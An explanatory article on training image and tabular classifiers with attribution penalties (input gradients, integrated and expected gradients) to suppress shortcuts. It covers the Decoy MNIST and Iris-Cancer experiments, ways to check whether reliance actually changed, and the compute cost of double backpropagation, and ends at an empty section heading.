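# Training models with attribution priors and explanation regularization

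## Attribution penalties and how their effect is tested

An attribution penalty is a term added to a neural network's training loss to influence which parts of the input its output depends on. The ordinary loss only compares outputs with labels, so a network that identifies horses by their shape can reach the same loss as one that identifies them by an incidental feature of the photographs. The two networks can also reach the same accuracy on any test images that share that feature.

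*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an accidental correlation in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 labelled photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag in the lower left corner. The researchers scored how much each pixel contributed to the output of a classifier built on Fisher vectors (a statistical summary of local image patches). On some horse pictures, the high scores were mostly on the tag. Cutting the tag out significantly weakened the classifier's output for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the output of a deep network fine-tuned on the same collection. Both models had excellent test accuracy, so accuracy alone did not reveal the difference.

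The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended task. Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse had learned to respond to the questioner's facial expressions.

A designer who knows about the tag could crop it out of every photograph, whereas an attribution penalty leaves the photographs unchanged. At each step, the training code scores how much the corner contributed to the output and adds to the loss a penalty that grows with the score, so training favours weights that give the corner a low score. The central question about the technique is whether a low score means that the output no longer depends on the tag.

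### Scoring the features

An attribution is a score for each input feature that measures how much the feature contributed to a model's output on one input. The simplest is the input gradient, the derivative of the output $f$ with respect to the feature:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call gradients the natural analogue of a linear model's coefficients. But a network's output can saturate, or flatten, once a feature is large enough, which leaves the input gradient near zero even though the output depends heavily on that feature.

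Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input, then multiplies the average for each feature by the change in that feature. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of information, such as an all-black image.

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

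The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. They also depend on the choice of baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline the factor $x_i - x'_i$ vanishes, and blood sugar receives no attribution at all. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced the single baseline with the training data $D$. Their expected gradients are integrated gradients averaged over baselines drawn from $D$:

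$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

A two-feature linear model illustrates the differences. Its score for "horse" is $f(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, where $x_1$ measures how horse-like the shapes in the photograph are and $x_2$ is 1 if the tag is present and 0 otherwise. A photograph with $x_1 = 3$ and the tag present scores $f = 9$. The baseline for integrated gradients is $(0, 0)$, and the training photographs average 1 for shape and 0.2 for the tag.

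| Attribution | Shape | Tag | Tag, if the photograph had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Expected gradients | 4 | 2.4 | −0.6 |

The integrated gradients sum to 9, which is $f(x) - f(0,0)$. The expected gradients sum to 6.4, which is 9 minus the average output of 2.6. Only the input gradient ranks the tag above the shape, although the model is the same in every row. The last column matters for penalties because integrated gradients give the tag a score of zero on a photograph without it, even though pasting it in would raise the output by 3.

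Every method requires such choices. Integrated gradients follow from several different lists of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each derivation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

### The loss, and what a designer can specify

The general form of the training problem, in the notation of Erion and colleagues, is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta; X, y) + \lambda\, \Omega\big(\Phi(\theta, X)\big)$$

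Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the ordinary prediction loss on inputs $X$ with labels $y$, $\Phi$ for the attributions on those inputs, and $\Omega$ for the function that turns the attributions into a single penalty. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the prediction loss.

Erion and colleagues interpret the penalty as a Bayesian prior, hence the name "attribution prior". Minimizing a loss such as squared error amounts to maximizing the likelihood of the labels, which is proportional to $\exp(-\mathcal{L})$ when the loss is suitably scaled. Adding $\lambda\Omega$ to the loss multiplies that likelihood by $\exp(-\lambda\Omega)$, which acts as a prior probability, so the minimum becomes the most probable set of weights given both the data and the prior. Penalizing squared attributions corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred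 on zero, and penalizing absolute values corresponds to a Laplace prior. A larger $\lambda$ makes either one narrower. The prior applies to attributions at particular inputs, though, and does not directly restrict the function anywhere that the training code does not compute a gradient.

The form of $\Omega$ depends on what the designer knows. A designer who knows that certain features are irrelevant can supply a mask $A$, with $A_i = 1$ for each irrelevant feature and 0 elsewhere, and penalize $\sum_i A_i \phi_i^2$, where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. For the horse photographs, the mask would cover the lower left corner. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced this penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons*, using input gradients as the attributions.

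A more demanding option is to set a target value $t_i$ for each feature and penalize $\sum_i (\phi_i - t_i)^2$. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) cites a text classifier by Liu and Avci trained with a target of 1 for toxic words and 0 for identity terms, the words that name social groups. Often the designer doesn't know in advance which features matter, or by how much, and can specify only a pattern. For instance, a penalty on $\sum_i |\phi_{i+1} - \phi_i|$ favours smooth attributions, in which neighbouring features have similar scores. Other penalties favour a few large scores among many near zero.

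Masks and targets often come from a rationale, the words or image region that a person marks as the reason for a label. Rationales are rough, so a quick box around an animal may cut off its legs and include a patch of grass. A penalty that treats the box as exact then pushes the model away from useful evidence. To allow for this, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a gentler penalty in *Where Not to Learn*. Their attribution method divides an image into regions and ranks them by how well each preserves the prediction when kept and how much it lowers the prediction when removed. One term penalizes the top-ranked region only if it overlaps too little with the annotated one. Another penalizes lower-ranked regions outside the annotation, in proportion to what they add to the prediction.

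This family of methods has many names, including explanation regularization, explanation supervision, attention supervision, explanation alignment, learning from explanation and "right for the right reasons" losses. The survey *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses "explanation-guided learning" for all of them.

### Testing whether the model changed

The case for attribution penalties, as Ross and colleagues state it, is that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, treat that conclusion as something to test, since a penalty might make the model depend on the intended features or might mainly make its attributions look better.

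Three terms distinguish these possibilities. Reliance is how much the model's output changes when someone changes or removes a feature. Plausibility is agreement between attributions and a human rationale. Fidelity, often called faithfulness, is agreement between attributions and the model's actual reliance. In the horse example, the heat map that highlighted the source tag had low plausibility and high fidelity, so it revealed that the model was relying on the wrong feature. If a penalty moved the high scores onto the horse, but adding the tag to an image of a Ferrari could still make the model classify it as a horse, plausibility would rise and fidelity would fall. The designer could then no longer use the heat map to detect the problem.

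Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithful it is to the model. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, since that would require knowing how the model works, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. Human labels cannot measure faithfulness either, because they reflect people's ideas of what the model *should* do.

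Four kinds of evidence help test the effect of an attribution penalty: scores from the attribution method used in the penalty, scores from other attribution methods, accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer correlates with the label, and the change in the model's output when the shortcut is edited.

Results from the guided attribution method are the easiest to get and the weakest evidence, because training minimized those same scores. The scores can fall because the output depends less on the tag, or because the function has flattened around the training photographs while the full step from "no tag" to "tag" still changes the output. The prediction loss somewhat favors the flattened solution, since the tag still helps predict the training labels. The linear model above can't flatten this way, because the tag's input gradient is the coefficient 3, which is also the amount the output rises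 when the tag appears. Any penalty that shrinks one shrinks the other. In a deep network, the gradient varies from point to point, so it can be small around the training photographs without being small all the way from "no tag" to "tag".

If a penalty changes a network's input gradients or integrated gradients, it must have changed the network's function somewhere, because these scores are the same for any two networks that compute the same function. The scores do not show whether the function changed on inputs where the tag is added or removed. A change in attention weights, which some networks use internally to combine parts of their input, does not even imply that the function changed. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to mimic another model's decisions while giving different explanations for them.

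Scores from other attribution methods are a better check if the methods differ enough. Dembinsky and colleagues trained with input gradients and then scored the finished models with six methods. Three were based on gradients: the input gradient itself, and SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which average gradients. The other three perturb the input. Occlusion covers parts of the image and records the change in output, LIME fits a simple model to the outputs on altered copies, and SHAP divides the output among the features by a rule from game theory. Agreement among the gradient methods is weak evidence, since a function that is flat around the input can lower several of their scores at once. Chen and colleagues also checked their classifiers with methods not used in training. They found better agreement with the annotated regions in most combinations of classifier and method, but this agreement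 is still a measure of plausibility.

Measuring a model's accuracy after changing a shortcut gives evidence of whether its behaviour depends on that shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a square in the upper left corner, whose colour matched the label in up to 95 per cent of the training images. They kept this relation in one test set and randomised the colour in another, where a model that relied on the square would lose accuracy. A successful penalty may well lower accuracy on the first test set, because the square still helps predict the label there.

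The test is harder to interpret with natural data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that half of their predictive performance disappeared on images from other hospitals. Simpler models and stricter labels did not close the gap, which left shortcuts as the best explanation. Some shortcuts, such as differences in how patients were positioned, carried over between the two datasets, so part of the remaining accuracy may also have been spurious. Ross and colleagues note that shrinking *all* input gradients can improve generalization on its own, so an improvement does not show that the mask singles out the right features.

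Editing the shortcut is the most direct way to measure how much a model relies on it. DeGrave and colleagues swapped laterality markers, the marks on an X-ray that show left and right, between images with and without COVID-19. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues object to such edits because an altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. DeGrave and colleagues therefore also swapped random patches of the same size, and the markers had a significantly larger effect. Dembinsky and colleagues tested their models on images with only the clothing or only the shortcut. Subtracting the shortcut-only accuracy from the clothing-only accuracy shows which evidence dominates.

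Comprehensiveness, one of the measures in the survey by Gao and colleagues, looks like a similar test but measures something different. It is how far the predicted probability drops when the features that an *attribution* ranks highest are removed. If the probability of "horse" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, comprehensiveness is 0.6. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain, so a low value is good. Both measure fidelity. A heat map that correctly identified the source tag would score well on both, even though the classifier would still misclassify the Ferrari.

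A clear drop in reliance may come from the new information in the designer's masks or boxes rather than from the penalty. Chen and colleagues gave control models the same annotations without an attribution loss. One established way to use such annotations is to paste the marked object onto random backgrounds, which breaks the link between background and label in the data. Chen and colleagues found gains in accuracy and in agreement with the annotations, but they declined to treat overlap with an annotated region as proof of causal reliance.

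## Digits with a misleading patch: penalizing input gradients

Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on data they built so that two different rules would fit the training labels. Their main test, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey square to a corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network can learn to use the digit, the square or both, and its test accuracy shows how much it relied on the square.

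The motivating example was an earlier model of patients with pneumonia, which had learned that asthma lowers the risk of returning to hospital. Asthma in fact makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatic patients in the data had received better initial care. Using the model to decide which patients needed care most urgently would have put asthmatic patients at risk.

### The loss

The argument for the penalty requires an explanation that is faithful to the model, and Ross and colleagues chose the input gradient. It is faithful by construction, but only in the sense that it describes exactly how the output responds to a very small change in the input. This is why they call it a first-order explanation.

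Input gradients are also fast enough to compute at every training step. In rough timings on a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain one Decoy MNIST prediction and the input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. At those speeds, one pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about 26 hours with LIME and about 3 seconds with input gradients.

The full loss is

$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

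where $n$ runs over the training examples, $k$ over the classes and $d$ over the input features. The term on the left is the ordinary cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives a high probability $\hat{y}_{nk}$ to the correct class. Ross and colleagues label it "right answers". The middle term, "right reasons", is the attribution penalty, and $A_{nd}$ is the mask value for feature $d$ of example $n$. The term on the right is a standard penalty on large weights. Since the middle term already contains a derivative, minimizing it takes double backpropagation, a second backward pass through the network.

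A designer could instead reward large gradients on the relevant features. Ross and colleagues decided against this for two reasons. First, even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the input is far from the decision boundary, because a small change there doesn't alter a confident prediction. Second, nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant feature should be, whereas the gradient on an irrelevant feature should be zero.

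They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, because masks can be imprecise and a penalized network can still use a marked feature if the data support it strongly enough. The mask can differ between examples, so it can mark a square that moves between corners. Examples without a mask contribute nothing to the middle term.

### What the penalty measures

The quantity inside the brackets is the gradient of the log probabilities summed over all the classes, including the wrong ones. Ross and colleagues report that log probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone.

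The case of two classes shows what the sum does. Let $z(x)$ be the logit, the network's raw score for one class, and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the probability it gives to that class. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to feature $d$ is $(1-p)\,\partial z/\partial x_d$, and the derivative of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p\,\partial z/\partial x_d$. Adding them gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}$$

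so the penalty on a marked feature is $(1-2p)^2$ times the squared slope of the logit. It vanishes at $p = 0.5$, however steep the logit is, and approaches the full squared slope as the prediction becomes certain.

Suppose that the score of the linear horse classifier, $2x_1 + 3x_2$, were a logit, possibly with a constant added. The slope for the source tag would then be 3 on every photograph. The penalty on the tag would still depend on the prediction:

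| Probability of "horse" | Penalty using summed log probabilities | Penalty using the gradient of $p$ itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 1.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 5.76 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 8.64 | 0.001 |

The right-hand column suggests one reason why log probabilities worked better. A network could shrink a penalty on the gradient of $p$ just by becoming more confident, which training on the cross-entropy encourages anyway. To shrink a penalty on the gradient of the summed log probabilities in this way, it would have to become less confident, which would tend to raise the cross-entropy.

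In slides for the 2017 conference talk, Ross and colleagues describe the summed log probabilities as a "distance from total uncertainty", because they equal the cross-entropy between a uniform guess and the prediction, up to a constant factor. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) calls the penalized gradient "certainty sensitivity". It measures how much a feature changes the network's confidence, which is not quite the same as how much it changes the answer.

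The difference can matter with ten digits. For $K$ classes with logits $z_k$ and probabilities $p_k$, the penalized gradient is $\sum_k (1-Kp_k)\,\partial z_k/\partial x_d$. When the network is nearly certain of one digit, this is (apart from its sign) the sum of the slopes of that digit's logit lead over each of the other nine. Slopes of opposite sign partly cancel, so if brightening the square makes a 5 look more like a 4 and less like a 6, the penalty underestimates the square's influence. Penalizing each class separately would avoid this, and Ross and colleagues mention it as a natural extension they did not try.

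### Switching between two rules

The simplest test used images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In every image of class 1, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Images of class 2 met neither condition. Either condition alone was therefore enough to classify every image correctly.

Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule each time Ross and colleagues retrained it from a new random start. When they masked the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. The change was gradual, and the network used a hybrid of both rules over a wide range of penalty weights and numbers of masks. A complete switch took on the order of 1,000 masked images, about 5 per cent of the dataset, but 50 were enough when they made sure that every training batch contained masked images.

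The evidence for the switch is the location of the large input gradients on 1,000 test images, so it comes from the guided attribution method. Accuracy could not confirm the switch because every image satisfied both rules or neither. More indirect evidence came from penalizing both sets of pixels, which reduced accuracy to chance, as expected if the network had nothing else to use. Ross and colleagues caution, though, that the very large penalty weight in that run could have caused the drop by itself.

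Masking every pixel except the corners also cut the number of examples the network needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy from almost 10,000 to fewer than 100. But masking only the corners lowered accuracy on small training sets. The top-row rule may be harder to learn, since three pixels can take different colours in 24 ways while four corners can match in only 4.

### Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer

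In Decoy MNIST, the square is 4 by 4 pixels and is placed in a randomly chosen corner. Its brightness in the training images is $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so a 0 has a white square and a 9 has a nearly black one. Ross and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On ordinary MNIST, it reached 98 per cent accuracy on the training images and 96 per cent on the test images.

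On the decoy images, training accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent and test accuracy fell to 55 per cent. In one error, the network mistook a 7 for a 3 because of its square. A network that used only the square would have scored about 10 per cent, so this network was also using the digit. When Ross and colleagues masked the square in every training image and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level of ordinary MNIST.

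In their other test with a planted shortcut, Iris-Cancer, each of the 100 examples joins 30 measurements of a breast tumour to four measurements of an iris flower whose species always agrees with the diagnosis. Across 350 random train-test splits, an unpenalized network averaged 92 per cent accuracy on the test examples, but 81 per cent when the flower measurements were removed from them. Networks trained with the flower measurements masked had nearly identical accuracy with and without them.

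Iris-Cancer also shows why it helps to check an attribution method against the model's behaviour. The fall in accuracy from 92 to 81 per cent shows that the unpenalized network relied on the Iris features, and its input gradients were large on them. LIME, however, identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, even when Ross and colleagues varied how it altered the inputs.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) repeated the Decoy MNIST experiment and scored the networks with LIME and Grad-CAM, two attribution methods that the penalty had not used. Grad-CAM builds a coarse heat map from the internal activations of a convolutional network. The attribution rows give the heat map's activation inside the square, in per cent.

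| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 78.9 | 98.8 |
| Input gradient on the square | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM on the square | 38.7 | 13.3 |
| LIME on the square | 59.8 | 32.1 |

The penalized network matched the 98.8 per cent accuracy that the same kind of network reached on images without squares. Its input gradients on the square fell to zero, but the square's Grad-CAM and LIME scores fell only partway. Some of the remaining score may be error in the methods, since Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse map to fit the image and can spread attribution into the corner. Some may also reflect real reliance on the square that is too weak to change the predicted digit. Either way, input gradients, which the penalty targeted during training, showed less reliance on the square than the other methods did.

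Friedrich and colleagues also varied the masks. Correct masks raised test accuracy by 19.9 percentage points, and masks that covered only part of the square raised it by 19.6. Arbitrary masks raised it by 3.3 points, so most of the gain came from the mask's location, not from smaller gradients in general. A few dozen correct masks were enough. The information in the masks also helped without an attribution penalty. A method that instead added copies of the training images with the square's influence removed reached 98.9 per cent, though it needed considerably more annotated images.

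### What random squares can show

A network that still relied on the square would get the digit wrong on images with random squares, whatever its gradients looked like, so accuracy on these images is evidence about the network's behaviour. Ross (2018), in the thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, concludes that the penalty changes why the model makes its predictions, and the accuracy figures for these datasets support that conclusion. They do not rule out a weak influence from the square, because accuracy is affected only when the influence is strong enough to change the predicted digit.

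The recovery was not guaranteed, because the penalty acts only on the gradient at the ten training shades, which are 25 grey levels apart. A network could in principle keep its output flat at each shade and jump from one digit to the next between them, which would let it predict the label perfectly from the square without incurring any penalty. The test accuracy shows that the networks did not do this to any serious extent. They were small, a second penalty kept their weights down, and the labels were easier to fit using the digit itself.

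That last condition makes Decoy MNIST an easy case. A network can reach 96 per cent accuracy from the digit alone, so it loses almost no accuracy by ignoring the square. The designer also knows what the shortcut is and can mask its exact pixels, which don't overlap the digit. Natural shortcuts are often harder to mask. A mask over a region of an image can't separate an object's colour from its shape, for example, and it can't cover a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

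The penalty did worse on harder data. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a version of the task with a decoy filling half the image, where it raised accuracy from 15.1 to only 72.5 per cent. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) found that the penalty lowered the area under the ROC curve of a classifier of skin-lesion photographs from 0.87 to 0.75 on images without the shortcut.

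### Choosing the penalty weight

The usual way to set $\lambda_1$ is to try several values and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. This fails when the validation images contain the same shortcut. A network that relies on the squares will do very well on those images, so this method tends to select a penalty too weak to have much effect.

Ross and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda_1$ without using validation accuracy, by increasing it until the cross-entropy and the attribution penalty have roughly the same magnitude. In most of their experiments this meant $\lambda_1 = 1000$. A mismatch of a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger weight, the network did no better than guessing, because the penalty is zero for a network that gives every digit a probability of one in ten on every image.

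The evidence for this rule is that the balanced setting had the highest *test* accuracy, on data where the shortcut no longer worked. Someone with a real dataset may have no such test data. The rule also compares two numbers that depend on the details of the problem, since the penalty is a sum over masked features and grows with the size of the mask. If a person can edit the shortcut by hand, a modest set of images edited that way would be a better guide.

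### Looking for other rules without masks

All of this assumes someone knows which features are irrelevant. For when no one does, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called find-another-explanation, which generates the masks from the networks themselves.

The procedure begins by training a network without a penalty and computing its input gradients on the whole training set. For each example, it masks every feature whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one. Ross and colleagues often used $c = 0.67$, which masked 2 to 5 per cent of the features. The procedure then trains a new network on the same data with a penalty on the gradients of the masked features, adds the features with large gradients in that network to the mask, and repeats. It stops when accuracy drops or the gradients stop changing. An expert then inspects the resulting networks, which fit the data in different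 ways, and chooses the one whose explanations make sense.

On the colour images, the procedure found the corner rule, then the top-row rule, and then nothing useful. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied heavily on the Iris features, and later ones had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition recovered the ordinary test accuracy even though nobody had marked the squares, but some of the last networks used the squares again. Ross and colleagues also tried the procedure on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. The words with the largest gradients changed from one network to the next and mostly remained sensible, but test accuracy was unstable.

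The expert's choice of network matters because, on Iris-Cancer, the network with the highest training accuracy relied on the Iris features. Choosing by training accuracy would have undone the benefit of the search. Instead of marking irrelevant features on many examples, the expert recognizes a bad rule from a few heat maps. This is less work, but the expert must still be able to judge whether a network's reasons are good.

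The search can also end too early. If one class lies in the upper right quadrant of a plane and the other in the lower left, either a vertical or a horizontal boundary separates them. An ordinary network usually learns a diagonal boundary that uses both coordinates, so the procedure masks both everywhere and leaves no unmasked input for the next network. The 2017 paper stated that when the search stops, the series has covered the space of possible models. In his thesis, Ross weakened this to "may have" and added the two-quadrant example.

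Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, replaced the sequence with $M$ networks trained at the same time:

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\sum_{m}\mathcal{L}(\theta_m; x, y) + \lambda\sum_{a<b}\cos^2\!\big(\nabla_x f_{\theta_a}(x),\, \nabla_x f_{\theta_b}(x)\big)\right]$$

The added term is zero when the gradients of every pair of networks are perpendicular, so a small step in the direction that changes one network's output fastest leaves the other's output unchanged. Two networks can use the same features if they combine them differently. On the quadrants, this produces one vertical and one horizontal boundary.

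A larger test had eight features and four rules, each using its own pair of features, and all four rules agreed on the training data. Logistic regression reached 99 per cent accuracy in training. It scored between 49 and 75 per cent on four test sets that each followed only one of the rules, because it had blended the rules. Four networks trained jointly with the new penalty each recovered one rule. Because the rules disagree on the test data, this experiment tests the networks' behaviour, which the original evidence from the colour images did not.

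The method failed when applied directly to images. Some pixels never vary in the training set, so a network can have enormous gradients on them without affecting any training prediction. Its overall gradient then points in a different direction from those of the other networks, and the penalty disappears even though the networks still use the same rule. Networks can also rely on alternate pixels, which makes their gradients perpendicular although they all recognize the same shape. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez therefore recommend first compressing each image into a few learned features and applying the penalty to those.

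## Differentiating through an attribution, and what it costs

An attribution penalty slows training because the code has to differentiate the network twice, first to get the attribution and then to find how each weight affects it. The method predates attribution priors by about 25 years. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, trained networks to keep their output steady when the input changed slightly, which improved their accuracy on new characters. They called the algorithm double backpropagation. In its classical form the loss is

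$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_x\, \ell(f(x), y)\rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss. The penalty has no mask, so it shrinks the gradient on every feature. Ross and colleagues later applied the same kind of computation to marked features alone.

Drucker and Le Cun derived the weight updates for a network with one hidden layer, and *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) extended them to networks of any depth. Standard software now derives the updates automatically, but Etmann's formulas show how much extra computation they take and which parameters the penalty does not affect.

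### The second backward pass

A network with one hidden unit, $f(x) = v\,\mathrm{relu}(wx)$, is enough to show the procedure. The function relu (for "rectified linear unit") returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose $v = 2$, $w = 3$ and $x = 1$, and the penalty is the squared input gradient weighted by $\lambda = 0.1$.

1. The forward pass computes the output. Here $wx = 3$, so the unit is active and $f = 6$.
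2. The first backward pass runs from the output to the input and multiplies the slopes of the operations on the way. They are 2 for $v$, 1 for the active unit and 3 for $w$, so the input gradient is $g = 6$.
3. The penalty is $\lambda g^2 = 0.1 \times 36 = 3.6$.
4. The second backward pass differentiates the penalty with respect to the weights. Its derivative with respect to $g$ is $2\lambda g = 1.2$. Since $g = vw$, the gradient is $1.2 \times 3 = 3.6$ for $v$ and $1.2 \times 2 = 2.4$ for $w$.

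The optimizer adds these gradients to those of the prediction loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty gradients alone would change $v$ to 1.64 and $w$ to 2.76, which lowers the input gradient to about 4.5 and the penalty to about 2.0. Any other positive $x$ would give the same numbers.

In a deep network, step 4 has to backpropagate through everything computed in steps 1 and 2. Etmann treats the forward and backward passes in those steps as a single network of twice the depth, an idea that goes back to Drucker and Le Cun, and applies ordinary backpropagation to it. The derivatives run through the backward pass first, from the input end to the output end, and then through the forward pass from output to input. This doesn't require the Hessian, the full matrix of second derivatives.

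### Biases in ReLU networks

Adding a bias to the unit gives $f(x) = v\,\mathrm{relu}(wx + b)$. With $x = 1$, the unit is active when $b$ is above −3, and the input gradient is then 6 and the penalty 3.6. Below −3, both are zero. Because the penalty is constant on each side of −3, the penalty's gradient with respect to $b$ is zero on both sides. Gradient descent on the penalty will therefore never lower the bias to switch the unit off.

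Etmann proves a general version of this. If all activations are ReLUs and the penalty applies to a linear output, such as a logit, the penalty gives every bias a gradient of exactly zero. The weights still get a gradient, so training works, but that gradient leaves out their effect on which units are active.

A penalty on log probabilities, like the one Ross and colleagues used, does depend on the biases, but only through the predicted probability $p$. With two classes, the penalty contains the factor $(1-2p)^2$, so changing a bias reduces it by moving $p$ towards 0.5.

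The sudden jump from 3.6 to zero could also make training unstable. Etmann argues that, in practice, averaging over a batch breaks a large jump into smaller ones, because different inputs switch the unit at different points. With $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ in the batch, the jumps come at $b = -3$ and $b = -6$, and each removes half of the average penalty. The bias gradient is still zero, because the average penalty is flat between the jumps.

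A smooth activation restores the missing gradient. Softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$, has a slope that rises gradually from 0 to 1. At $b = -3$ its slope is one half, so $g = 3$, the penalty is 0.9, and so is the gradient for the bias. Gradient descent then lowers the bias, which makes the unit less active. A smooth activation gives the penalty more ways to change the network, but it isn't required. Erion and colleagues trained ReLU networks with attribution penalties, so Rieger and colleagues are too strict when they state that gradient penalties require every component of the network to be twice differentiable.

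### Time and memory

Etmann measures computation by counting multiplications by a layer's weights, the slowest operation in most networks. For $L$ layers, ordinary training takes $2L - 1$ multiplications and classical double backpropagation takes $4L - 1$. A penalty on the gradient of something other than the loss takes $5L - 2$ in general, because the code can reuse less of the computation, but only $4L - 1$ with ReLUs and a linear output. For ten layers these counts are 19, 39 and 48, so training with a gradient penalty should take about 2 to 2.5 times as long.

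Rieger and colleagues measured the computational overhead on Decoy MNIST with a small convolutional network and batches of 64 images. They compared gradient penalties with their own method, which uses contextual decomposition to compute attributions for groups of features during the forward pass.

| Penalty | Seconds per pass over the data | Peak GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 0.027 |
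| Input gradients | 11.2 | 0.046 |
| Expected gradients | 17.8 | 0.046 |
| Contextual decomposition | 17.1 | 0.068 |

Penalizing input gradients made training 2.4 times slower, close to the factor of 2.6 that Etmann's general formula gives for a network with four layers of weights. Expected gradients took longer, at least partly because they evaluate the gradient at a point between two images, which requires a separate forward pass.

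Memory use rises because the second backward pass needs intermediate results from both earlier passes. Rieger and colleagues write that even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles memory use, but they measured an increase of 70 per cent. They expect the ratios to vary with the network and the batch size. For photographs of skin lesions, they used VGG-16, a much larger network, and had to limit batches to 16 images when penalizing input gradients. They left expected gradients out of that comparison because the method was too slow and needed too much memory.

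Erion and colleagues disputed this. When they trained all of VGG-16 on the same photographs, input gradients and expected gradients ran at almost the same speed, and both were faster and used less memory than contextual decomposition. Rieger and colleagues had instead frozen the early layers and computed the attributions up to that point once, in advance. A gradient penalty on the pixels can't skip the frozen layers, because the gradient has to pass through them to reach the image.

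Which method is faster therefore depends on the task. Erion and colleagues accept that contextual decomposition is likely to be faster when most of the network is frozen and the designer needs scores for only a few groups of features. Scoring every feature separately with it would take an extra forward pass for each one.

Penalizing each class separately would avoid cancellation between classes, but it takes more computation. This is also a reason to penalize a sum over classes, as Ross and colleagues did. With ten layers and ten classes, separate penalties would need 300 multiplications, compared with 19 for ordinary training. Etmann found a way to combine part of the work in ReLU networks, reducing the 300 to 219.

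### Sampling instead of integrating

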